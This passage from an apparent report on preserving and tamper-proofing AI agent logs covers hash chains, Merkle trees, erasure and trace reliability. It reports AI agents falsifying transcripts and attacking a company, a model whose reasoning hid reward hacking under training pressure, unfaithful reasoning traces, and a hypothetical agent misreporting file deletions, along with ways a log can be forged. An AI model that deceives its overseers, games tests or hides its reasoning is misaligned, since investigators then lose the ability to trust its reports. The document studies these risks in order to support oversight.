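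OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and forced it to break its promises to users. One user asked to join the case, comparing the order to mass surveillance, but Wang denied the request. The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June.

The hold lasted about four and a half months. In October, Wang approved the parties' agreement to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order and keep preserving logs from accounts that the publishers had identified by their email domains.

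The dispute then moved from keeping conversations to disclosing them. The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

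The 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so they included none that the order had saved from deletion in 2025. The order may still have served a purpose, since the publishers could not have known in May which conversations they would need. But it suspended deletion for a vast number of people unconnected to the case, and the main disclosure came from logs that OpenAI had kept anyway.

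A company that keeps agent logs for safety investigations runs the same risk. Even if it promises that its own staff will read the logs only after an incident, a court could order it to hand them to someone else.

### Combining tiers with early holds

The shop's sample schedule already has tiers, but the law or the evidence may require changes. If the shop offers the enquiry agent in the EU for a high-risk use, keeping its logs for 90 days will be too short once the AI Act's duties apply. If most refund disputes surface within five months, keeping the refund agent's logs for two years may be hard to justify, and the shop could cut the period to one year. It could also make the refund logs searchable for only the first six months and require approval to restore anything older.

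Early holds would let the shop keep these periods fairly short. Staff on call should be able to place a provisional hold as soon as they see something they cannot explain, without waiting for a lawyer or proof of harm. Reasonable triggers include a security alert, an agent using a tool in an unexpected way, a complaint, or a warning from another company. The hold should cover the run, any other runs that used the same server or account, and the configuration records. The shop should also ask the developer and the payment company to preserve their copies. The hold could lapse after 30 days unless somebody reviews it and gives a reason to continue.

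Placing a hold on specific logs intrudes on privacy far less than keeping everyone's logs for longer. If one enquiry run in a thousand leads to a hold, the shop sets aside about 900 conversations a year, whereas a six-month rule would have it keep an extra 228,000 at all times. A hold on a shared server could be much larger and might include thousands of customers who did nothing unusual. The shop could limit the intrusion by copying the held logs to separate storage and recording who opens them.

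Holds cannot replace the basic retention period, because they depend on somebody noticing a sign of trouble in time. There was apparently no sign of the false police tip for about two months, so only a longer retention period could have saved its log. A shop that relied on holds and deleted everything else after a week would keep logs only of the incidents it suspected within that week.

Somebody also needs to be responsible for ending each hold. When the shop releases a hold, it should delete any log whose normal retention period has passed, and keep a note of what it held, why and for how long. Otherwise the provisional holds will accumulate, and customers who were told that the shop would delete their conversations after 90 days may learn years later that those conversations have been stolen.

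## Can a log be made unalterable?

A retention schedule can stop a log from disappearing too soon, but it doesn't stop anyone from editing it. The shop employee who changed the kettle's delivery date in the refund agent's log meant well, but another person, or an agent with administrator rights, might make the same edit to hide a mistake. The shop can try to prevent such edits or arrange the log so that any edit will show. Prevention works against most people, but detection can also expose edits made by the people who run the system.

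### Preventing edits

The easiest precaution is to separate permissions. The scaffold gets an account that can add entries to the log store but cannot change or delete them, the agent gets no account there, and the people who run the agent do not administer the store. This fails if an intruder gains administrator access. OpenAI's agents gained that access in July 2026, and METR could not rule out that they had edited the message board it was using as evidence.

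Write-once storage (WORM, for "write once, read many") prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing a record until a fixed date. In the 1990s this usually meant optical discs that a drive could not rewrite, but software can now enforce the same lock. Write-once storage protects a log well once the log is stored. However, an outsider who reads the log years later has to trust the company or its storage provider that the lock was on the whole time.

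### What US securities law accepts

Broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, may be tempted to alter their records after a bad trade. In 1997, their regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), required them under Rule 17a-4 to keep any electronic records in write-once form. In 2003, the SEC accepted locks that combined hardware and software, and in 2019 it accepted locks that used software alone.

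In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. Its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, explains that a firm may now use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail from which the firm can recreate the original record. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and, if a person was responsible, who that was. It must also include any other information needed to show that the record is authentic.

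According to the SEC in the Federal Register (2022), many firms worked from ordinary databases and copied records into write-once systems only to satisfy the rule. SEC staff also usually asked for the ordinary version, and requested the write-once copy only if they suspected that someone had altered the records. An incident investigator needs the write-once copy mainly for such cases, so its rare use is a poor argument against keeping it.

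Some in the industry wanted a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC rejected it because it sets no specific, testable result. An examiner can test an audit trail by asking for the original of a record that has since changed.

Write-once storage and an audit trail both preserve the original, but they handle corrections differently. With write-once storage, the employee who learned the kettle's real delivery date would have to leave the agent's log alone and add a dated note, as archivists recommend. An audit trail would let the employee overwrite the date and would keep the old one in the background, where a hurried reader might miss it. Write-once storage is therefore closer to the archival principle for a finished log, which nobody has a good reason to change. The audit trail suits the order database, where the shop needs to correct the date and an investigator needs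 to see what the agent read there on 20 March.

The SEC's treatment of drafts would be a bad model for agent logs. The audit trail covers only the final records that the rules require, so a firm doesn't have to keep every version of a trade list that changes through the day. Applied to agents, this approach could give a company an excuse not to keep reasoning traces, as could the US National Archives' rule on intermediary records.

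An audit trail needs its own protection, because an administrator who can change a record may also be able to change the trail.

### Linking entries with hashes

A hash function turns text of any length into a short number of fixed length, its hash. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, produces 256-bit hashes. The same text always gives the same hash, but the smallest change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Finding a second text with the same hash should take more computing than anyone could do in practice.

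If the shop stored a separate hash for each log entry, an editor could simply replace an entry and its hash together. A hash chain makes this harder because each hash also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table applies the formula to four entries from the refund run, then changes the delivery date in entry 2. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

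| Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer reports a cracked kettle | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Database gives delivery date: ~~3 March~~ 3 February | a94b | 61f0 |
| 3. Returns page allows thirty days | 05d2 | b7a3 |
| 4. Payment system refunds £40 | e38f | 2d96 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the hashes stop matching at entry 2. If the employee replaces the stored a94b with 61f0, entry 2 passes the check but entry 3 fails, because its stored hash depended on a94b. To hide the edit, the employee has to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

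### Two ways round the chain

Anyone who can write to the whole log can easily replace every hash. *AuditWeave* (2026), a system for recording AI-assisted work, chained about 44,600 entries per second on one processor core in its published tests. If each of the shop's million runs a year has 20 entries, a forger working at that speed could rebuild the entire year's chain in under eight minutes, and the new chain would be consistent.

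A forger can also delete the newest entries. If the shop deletes entry 4, the other three still form a valid chain, with no record that the agent paid the customer.

Schneier and Kelsey partly solved the first problem in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). In their method, a machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, so an intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key and cannot forge the morning's entries. A separate trusted machine keeps the starting key and can check the log. The method does not protect entries written after the intruder takes control, and it does not stop a company that has kept the starting key from forging its own log.

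In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much tampering a hash chain detects. They altered a simulated agent log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, which has no later hash to check it against. It revealed no forks, in which a company keeps two valid versions of a log and shows them to different people. The 90% detection rate for edits and deletions overstates the protection, because the simulated forger did not recompute the later hashes, and one who did would have escaped detection at all ten positions.

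### Lodging the latest hash outside

The remedy is to give the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. Suppose the shop deposits e38f on the evening of 20 March. A week later, the employee edits entry 2 and rebuilds the chain, which now ends in 2d96. Anyone who compares the new hash with the deposited one will see that somebody has changed the log. They will also notice if entry 4 is missing, since no chain of three entries will produce e38f. The outside party needs to keep only 32 bytes and learns nothing useful about the customer from them.

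Linking hashes to prove dates goes back to *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991). Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain the logic. To prove that a document existed before a certain moment, somebody has to use it to cause an event that others can observe, such as lodging its hash with an outsider. Proving that a document was made after a certain moment requires it to include something that nobody could have predicted, such as a random number that the outsider issued that day.

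If the server for OpenAI's message board had lodged a hash of the board elsewhere every hour, METR could have checked whether anyone had altered the older messages. Instead, METR had to judge whether the agents had a motive to tamper.

The entries written since the last lodging remain exposed. If the shop lodges a hash at 14:00 and an intruder takes control at 14:50, the intruder can rewrite fifty minutes of log, which probably include the traces of the break-in. More frequent lodging shortens this period but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the cost of lodging hashes on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers copy), and on a cheaper network built on top of it:

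| Entries between lodgings | Exposed period, at one entry per second | Cost per 100,000 entries, cheaper network | Cost per 100,000 entries, Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The price estimates are based on computing work measured on a test network and on assumed typical fees, so actual prices could differ a lot. At the cheaper rate, an organization that recorded a hash every minute would pay about $1,200 a year.

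A log may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. If the parties to a possible dispute have agreed on an auditor, they may find a time-stamping service or a public log cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is most useful to parties who have not agreed on anyone to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test the alternatives against each other. The outside party must be independent, and "Who should hold the logs?" discusses who it should be. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator keeps an append-only log itself, people still have to trust the operator.

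The outsider should also raise an alarm if a hash arrives late, because a company could delay one while it rewrites the newest entries. For the maintenance agent, the scaffold could lodge a hash before each command that uses an administrator password, so that the record of what led up to the command is safe before the agent can change it.

### Checking one entry among a million

A customer who disputes a refund may want proof that the shop's log entry is genuine. With a hash chain, the customer would have to recompute every hash from that entry to the next lodged hash, which could mean reading thousands of entries about other people.

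A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. For the four entries of the refund run, the shop first computes a hash of each entry, A, B, C and D. It then combines them:

AB = H(A, B)

CD = H(C, D)

root = H(AB, CD)

The shop lodges only the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, it gives the customer the entry and two hashes, A and CD. The customer computes B from the entry, AB from A and B, and the root from AB and CD. If the result matches the lodged root, the entry was in the log when the shop lodged it and has not changed since. This is called an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing readable about the other three entries.

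Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof contains about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the shorter one. Say the shop lodges the root of the first four entries at noon and the root of all eight entries at one o'clock. It also supplies a single hash that covers entries 5 to 8. Anyone can combine this hash with the noon root and check that the result matches the one o'clock root. If the shop had changed any of the first four entries since noon, the result would not match. Logs whose length is not a power of two need a few more hashes, but the proof stays small.

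Crosby and Wallach developed efficient trees of this kind for logs in 2009. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to agents' actions, reports that they showed a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 KB. The largest use so far is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. If somebody obtains a false certificate for a bank's website, the bank can find it in the log, and the log's operator cannot remove it undetected. The system covers billions of certificates, so size is unlikely to be an obstacle for agent logs.

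### Agent logs with hashes

Several papers from 2026 combine these methods for agent logs. *NovaFabric* (2026), for example, seals the complete record of an agent's session with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle tree.

These methods need little computing time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, and each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. Most of the extra space came from recording more details about each action, and the hashes and trees added only about 36 bytes. Recording the shop's 20 million entries a year would take 16 minutes of computing, plus some time to prepare each lodging. *AuditWeave*'s chained entries took 93 times as long to record as entries in an ordinary list, but a single call to a language model typically takes far longer than recording either kind of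 entry. These tests mostly used artificial data, but Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 actions from real coding agents and found lower overhead.

Their recorder deliberately leaves out reasoning traces, which is a serious drawback for investigators. They argue that traces differ between models, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by a provider's ban on logging them. Those are reasons for caution about storing traces, but the hashing works equally well on any text. An organization that can obtain the traces should include them.

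Standards are at an earlier stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, publishes drafts that anyone can submit. One such draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), proposes a common log format with a hash chain and optional signatures. A signature would identify whose key signed an entry, but a company could still rewrite its own log and sign it again. Two other drafts involve parties outside the company. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) adapts Certificate Transparency to agents and issues receipts for entries. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) would register records with a transparency service so that nobody can later deny the records existed.

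None of these is an adopted standard. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an IETF draft on records of agents' conversations, states that such drafts are valid for at most six months and should count only as work in progress. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act does not require any particular protection against tampering.

Even the best of these systems protects only the entries it receives. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that every hash remains valid when the scaffold fails to log an action. A false entry is also as easy to seal as a true one (see "Does an unaltered log tell the truth?").

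### When a customer asks for erasure

The GDPR lets people require a company to erase their personal data in many circumstances. If the customer with the cracked kettle makes this request and the shop deletes entry 1, nobody can recompute the chain from the beginning. An investigator could not tell whether the shop had obeyed the law or destroyed evidence.

The usual solution is to make the entry unreadable without removing it:

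1. The scaffold encrypts each entry with its own random key.
2. It builds the hash chain from the encrypted entries, so that anyone can check the chain without reading them.
3. It keeps the keys in a separate store.
4. When the shop has to erase an entry, it destroys every copy of that entry's key, including those in backups.

After step 4, the chain still verifies. The shop can prove that an entry existed at that place in the log, that nobody has changed the encrypted text, and that every other entry is intact, but it can no longer prove what the customer wrote. If the customer kept a copy of the message and later needs it as evidence, nobody can check the copy against the log.

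How much else survives depends on what the shop left unencrypted. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps a record that each decision was made and what its outcome was. An investigator can then still check whether the agent had permission to pay. But if the time and amount are also visible, the shop might be able to work out whose refund it was.

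The keys also have to be independent. Bindschaedler and colleagues generate the keys for a batch of entries from one batch key, and generate the batch keys from a master key. This lets a company give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand, but destroying an entry's key doesn't permanently remove it, because anyone with the batch key can generate it again. Anyone with the master key can likewise regenerate a destroyed batch key. Random keys avoid this problem, and at 32 bytes each, the shop's 20 million keys a year would take up only 640 MB.

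### What the European authorities say about the residue

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this method in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, published in final form on 7 July 2026. Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a chain that a single organisation runs for itself, as the shop would, but the EDPB says their protective measures could be useful for any blockchain that handles personal data.

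The EDPB treats encrypted personal data as personal data, and hashes of personal data too. Destroying the key makes the encrypted text unreadable only if the key hasn't already leaked, and only until somebody breaks the encryption. The EDPB expects even the best encryption to become obsolete if the text is kept indefinitely. It also says a company cannot refuse to erase data just because its log doesn't allow deletion.

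The EDPB distinguishes plain hashes from those that include a secret key or a long random value, known as a salt. Once a company destroys the key or salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original text. A plain hash of a short entry gives much weaker protection. If an entry contains only a six-digit order number, a computer can find the number by hashing all million possibilities in about a second. This weakness could affect formats such as Sharif's, which protects privacy partly by recording hashes of inputs and outputs.

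The shop can erase entries more completely than a public blockchain allows because it controls its own copies. It can store the encrypted entries separately and build the chain from their hashes alone. To erase an entry, it destroys the key and deletes the encrypted text. Only the hash remains, so a future advance in code-breaking would have nothing to decrypt. Before the lock expires, however, the shop cannot delete encrypted text held in write-once storage and has to rely on destroying the key.

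The remaining hash may still count as personal data, depending on who holds it. The EDPB accepts that a company can answer an erasure request by making the data on a chain effectively anonymous. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation version, say that the chance of identifying someone need not be zero, only insignificant in practice, and that data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The outsider with a lodged hash that covers thousands of entries probably holds nothing personal. The shop might hold personal data if it can match the time of an emptied entry to its payment records. Data that is anonymous today can also become personal again as technology improves.

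The law firm Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final text for not explaining when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. Until regulators or courts explain this, destroying the key and deleting the encrypted text is a sensible precaution, but the shop can't be certain it satisfies the law.

Key destruction also gives a dishonest employee a way to hide evidence, because the chain stays valid whatever the reason for destroying a key. The shop should require two people to approve each destruction, and block it for any entry under a legal hold. It should also record the date and reason in a new chain entry, much as *aiAuthZ* records its own redactions. An investigator who finds an unreadable entry with no such record will know which key to ask about.

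## Does an unaltered log tell the truth?

If Anthropic had sealed its transcript of the false police tip with a hash chain on the day of the run, anyone could now check that nobody had changed a word since. The transcript would be excellent evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 told the Philadelphia police it remembered seeing someone near the scene of a murder. But the model had seen no one, so the transcript would be worthless as evidence about the murder itself.

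The seal protects the log's integrity but does not make a false statement in it reliable. Incident investigators can still use an authentic record of an agent's false statement, because that statement may be what they are investigating. Duranti's claim that "authentic, unreliable records are of no use to present and future users" is therefore too strong for them, but they do need to know which entries they can treat as facts.

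### Several writers in one log

Duranti considers a record reliable if it has a competent author and a complete form, and was created by a controlled procedure. An agent's log is hard to judge as a whole because it has several authors. The scaffold writes times and tool calls, the tools write their replies, and the model writes reasoning and messages.

Competence here means being the right party to record a particular fact. The scaffold is competent to record that it requested a £40 refund at 10:32, because it sent the request. The payment company's system is competent to record whether the money moved. If the model writes "I have refunded your £40", it is only repeating what it read in the payment system's reply, or should have read there. Duranti also wants the author to have a duty to be accurate or a direct interest in accuracy. A clerk can lose a job over careless entries, but nobody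 can discipline a model that way, and its training may have rewarded text that satisfied a grader over correct text. Responsibility therefore has to rest with people. In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, Duranti and two colleagues write that reliability is the sole responsibility of the individual or organisation that makes the record. For the refund log, that means the shop, and also the developer for any part of the log it produces.

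The elements of form that institutions most often require are a date and a signature. The date ties the author to the action, and the signature makes somebody answerable for the content. A scaffold can easily supply the date, although the transcripts OpenAI gave METR had no times for individual actions. An identifier for the component that wrote each entry can partly replace a signature because it shows where the text came from, but the organization still has to name a person or department that answers for that component.

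Agent logs meet the procedural requirement for reliability better than the others, but only partly. Duranti held that the more detailed the rules and the more settled the routine, the more reliable the records, and a scaffold follows the same routine every time. The reasoning trace is the exception, because the scaffold controls when the trace enters the log but no rule determines what the model must put in it. The trace most closely resembles what Duranti calls a draft, which results from a series of unregulated steps on the way to a finished document.

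Duranti's example of two memos suggests how to read such a mixed file. A manager signs one memo and sends it through the records office, and emails the other straight to an employee. Both are originals, but the employee can act on the signed memo and should check the emailed one. In the refund log, the tool calls are like the signed memo, and everything the model wrote is like the emailed one.

### Writing for an expected reader

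Jenkinson trusted archives for a different reason. He thought they were impartial because their makers were not writing for historians. A medieval clerk might cheat the tax collector, but had no motive to mislead a historian about the price of wool. Jenkinson thought a researcher who understood the clerk's purpose could allow for any lies in the record.

Agents sometimes write with a reader in mind. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents believed the benchmark's scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not reached the answer in the intended way. OpenAI had built no such check, and the agents got the idea from the paper describing the benchmark. Expecting a reader was enough to give them a motive to falsify entries, and METR later found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

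Jenkinson's defence fails here because the scorer, who is the expected reader, and the later investigator both want to know whether the agent broke the rules. Any slant meant for the scorer also misleads the investigator. On matters that don't interest a scorer, such as which version of a program the agent installed, the transcripts may be as impartial as the clerk's record of wool prices.

A model's expectation that someone will read its log can also distort the record of its actions more than the record of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has published a trace in which a model is instructed not to use code for its intermediate calculations. The model considers using code anyway, reasons that whoever inspects the conversation will see the tool call, and decides to obey. A log of tool calls alone would show that the model followed its instructions, but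 not the reason given in the trace, which is that it expected to be caught if it used code.

### When training puts pressure on the trace

During training, a grader, usually an automatic one, checks a model's work. If the grader can see the reasoning trace and penalises signs of cheating, the model can score better by cheating less or by mentioning it less.

Google disclosed an accident of this kind in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to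 hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Yet features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how badly this could mislead somebody who counted admissions. Assume that the true number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126:

| | Start of training | End of training |
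|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |

Admitted shortcuts fall by about a tenth, while the actual number of shortcuts rises by a quarter and silent shortcuts become four times as common.

In a comparable run where Google had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the run with the penalty was a single small one, and at its end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Research from 2025, which Ezell and colleagues cite, had already found that strong penalties on reasoning about cheating can lead models to hide it.

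Google says the episode illustrates why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An investigator reading a trace years later would want to know whether the developer had followed that policy, but could not tell from the trace. The training documentation should therefore record whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning, including by accident. In archival terms, such rewards and penalties are part of the procedure that created the record.

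### How often the real reason is missing

Traces can also leave things out without such pressure. Researchers usually measure this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model reports following it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without hints, then again with six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer to each question. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own earlier choice, and a third to someone's unauthorised access to the answer key.

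In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a written hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7% of the cases, so about three influenced answers in ten came with reasoning that left out the influence. The rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not clearly better. It also depended on the hint:

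| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% |
| Stolen access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models were most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules and least likely to mention ordinary social pressure. This is mildly encouraging for anyone investigating deliberate misconduct, but less so for anyone reviewing the refund agent's log, because that agent is more likely to go wrong when a customer insists.

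These percentages are less precise than they look. Young's second method, which searched for key phrases and referred unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, partly because a trace can mention the professor without stating that the model relied on the professor's opinion. An earlier study by Anthropic found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, against Young's 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different standard for judging the traces and possible updates to the model explain the gap. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model in such tests might have given the hinted answer even without the hint. Young's comparison with an unhinted run reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model with two likely answers may switch between them by chance.

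Planted hints are also artificial, but omissions occur without them. Researchers can ask a model two yes-or-no questions that should have opposite answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answer both the same way and give a different argument for each. It found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, though not entirely so.

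For an investigator, the practical question is how much a trace's silence proves. Suppose the shop suspects that a hidden instruction on a web page influenced its agent, and thinks the chance is 50% before reading the trace. The trace does not mention the instruction. If influenced agents stay silent 30.3% of the time, as in Young's overall result, and uninfluenced agents never claim to have been influenced, the chance becomes:

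(0.5 × 0.303) / (0.5 × 0.303 + 0.5 × 1) = 23%

With the 64.5% silence rate for the "earlier answer" hint, the probability would be 39%. Silence therefore makes it less likely that the web page influenced the agent, but is far from ruling it out. Young's rates come from models answering multiple-choice questions, so the true figure for the shop's agent could be well outside this range.

Future traces may show less of an agent's reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. If they are right, even a complete log of an Astra agent would leave out more of the reasoning behind its actions.

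### Why keep the traces, then?

Reasoning traces are still useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that monitoring them will miss some misbehaviour, but recommend investing in it alongside other methods. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during coding tasks. Monitoring the reasoning could catch reward hacking far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. During an evaluation, one OpenAI agent wrote openly in its trace that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass. Even the agents in the Hugging Face case, which expected a scorer to read their transcripts, wrote enough about their aims for METR to reconstruct why they attacked the company.

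Final answers are usually a worse record than reasoning traces. Young searched both for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. A short answer to a multiple-choice question would naturally leave out most of the reasoning, so Young may be too suspicious in taking this as evidence that models suppress what they know. Either way, a company that keeps only the messages its agents send to customers would lose most of these mentions.

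An admission of misconduct in a trace also deserves more weight than the absence of one. If a trace contains a plan to skip the tests and the next tool call skips them, an innocent explanation is unlikely. If the trace gives a respectable reason for an action, the investigator should check that reason against a record the model did not write.

### Records that somebody else made

Archivists have long relied on this kind of check. The rules Duranti lists for making records reliable include making different people responsible for recording the same fact and requiring the writer to report it to several recipients at once. In Roman towns, officials copied private agreements into public registers, and the copies could be more reliable than the originals because the officials followed a public procedure.

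An agent's actions often leave such records without anyone planning it. A refund, for example, appears in the payment company's books and on the customer's bank statement. OpenAI and Hugging Face used separate evidence of this kind to connect their two incidents.

Two records corroborate each other only if their makers learned the fact separately. For example, when a courier gave the wrong delivery date for a cracked kettle, the order database and the agent's log both showed that date, 3 March, because one had been copied from the other.

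### When the agent and the server disagree

Suppose the shop asks its maintenance agent to free disk space by deleting duplicate photographs that customers attached to complaints. The next morning the agent reports that it deleted 1,200 duplicates after comparing each with the copy it kept. The server's log shows 1,540 deletions, all by the maintenance account.

| Fact | Agent's account | Server's log | Which to trust |
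|---|---|---|---|
| How many files are gone | 1,200 | 1,540 | The server's log |
| Whether the agent compared them | Yes, every one | It opened 1,200 pairs and none of the other 340 files | The server's log, if it records every file opened |
| Who deleted the other 340 | Not mentioned | The maintenance account | Neither alone; check the scaffold's record of tool calls |
| Why | The trace notes that the 340 had the same names as other files | Nothing | The trace, provisionally |
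| Whether customers lost anything | No | Nothing | Neither; ask the backup company and the customers |

The server's log is better evidence of the number because the server carried out the deletions and recorded each one as it happened. The log can still be misleading, because some systems log a request when they accept it, even if the deletion later fails. This agent also has administrator passwords for the server, so the investigator should look for a record the agent could not have changed. If the backup company held 9,000 photographs the night before and 7,460 the night after, with no new ones added, the difference of 1,540 supports the server's figure.

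The third row could clear the agent, because an account name identifies only a set of permissions and another program might use the same account. If the scaffold's tool calls cover only 1,200 deletions, the agent's report may have been correct, and the shop should look for another program that used the account. If the tool calls include a second command that deleted the 340, the report was wrong.

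If the second command is there, the reason for it appears only in the trace, since a server does not record why anyone deletes a file. The reason given, that the names matched, is plausible, and the shop can check whether they did. But the shop had also told the agent to free 20 gigabytes, and the first 1,200 deletions had freed only 15. This shortfall does not appear in the trace, but Young's results suggest that it may still have influenced the agent. To find out, the shop would have to give the same model the same task several times with and without the target, and count how often it deletes files it has not compared.

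## Who should hold the logs?

Several parties hold the records that could settle the dispute over the deleted photographs. The shop has the server's log and the scaffold's record of tool calls, the backup company can count the photographs, and the model's developer may have the only readable copy of the full reasoning trace. Any of them might also be at fault. The shop could have given careless instructions, the developer could have trained the model badly, and the backup company could have lost some of the files it held.

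### What each party has after a refund

The table shows who normally has which records after one run of the refund agent.

| Holder | Records | What the records might reveal about the holder |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Inputs and outputs of the model, the full reasoning trace, results of its own filters, the checkpoint, training records | A fault in the model |
| The shop, as deployer | System prompt, scaffold logs, configuration record, order database, and whatever reasoning the developer passes on | Careless instructions or excessive permissions |
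| The payment company and other tool providers | Server logs of each request and reply | A faulty tool or an unannounced change |
| The customer | Messages, bank statement, the kettle | A false claim |

The developer may delete its share of the logs within weeks, or never store it if the shop has a zero-retention agreement. If the shop uses the model through a cloud company, that company may hold the inputs and outputs instead.

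Outsiders harmed by an agent can hold records too. Hugging Face reconstructed around 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to TechSpot. OpenAI could not have edited or withheld that evidence, so it is a useful check on OpenAI's own account.

Developers usually keep the full reasoning trace to themselves. In 2025, the developer documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered most customers only a summary in readable form:

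| Developer | Full trace | Summary | Encrypted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not available through the API | On request | On request, to send back with the next message |
| Anthropic (Claude 4 models) | Only by arrangement with the company | Yes | Yes |
| Google (Gemini) | Not available through the API | On request | Yes, as a "thought signature" |

These terms vary by model, so a deployer should check them again whenever it switches. Competition is one reason for them. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw text of the model's reasoning.

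If only the summary survived, an investigator could easily lose the one sentence that explains a mistake. The shop can't read the encrypted form, but it can store it with the rest of the log. An investigator could then ask the developer to decrypt it, even after the developer has deleted its own copy. However, developers supply the encrypted text so that a model can continue its work, and they may not keep the keys for years.

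A deployer that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machines avoids this problem because it can keep the full trace and the checkpoint itself.

### Custody when the holder may be at fault

Jenkinson, the English archivist who wanted offices to choose their own records, defined archives partly by their custody. The people responsible for a transaction, or their legitimate successors, had to have preserved the document for their own information. An archivist then had to be able to show "an unblemished line of responsible custodians" from that office to the present. If letters had spent ten years in a stranger's attic, nobody could tell what the stranger had added or removed.

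Requiring an unbroken line of custody is a good rule against tampering by outsiders. It is much weaker when the first custodian is the suspect, because the line then leads back to the party with a motive to alter the record. Jenkinson's approach does recommend documenting the handover by noting who released the log, who received it and when.

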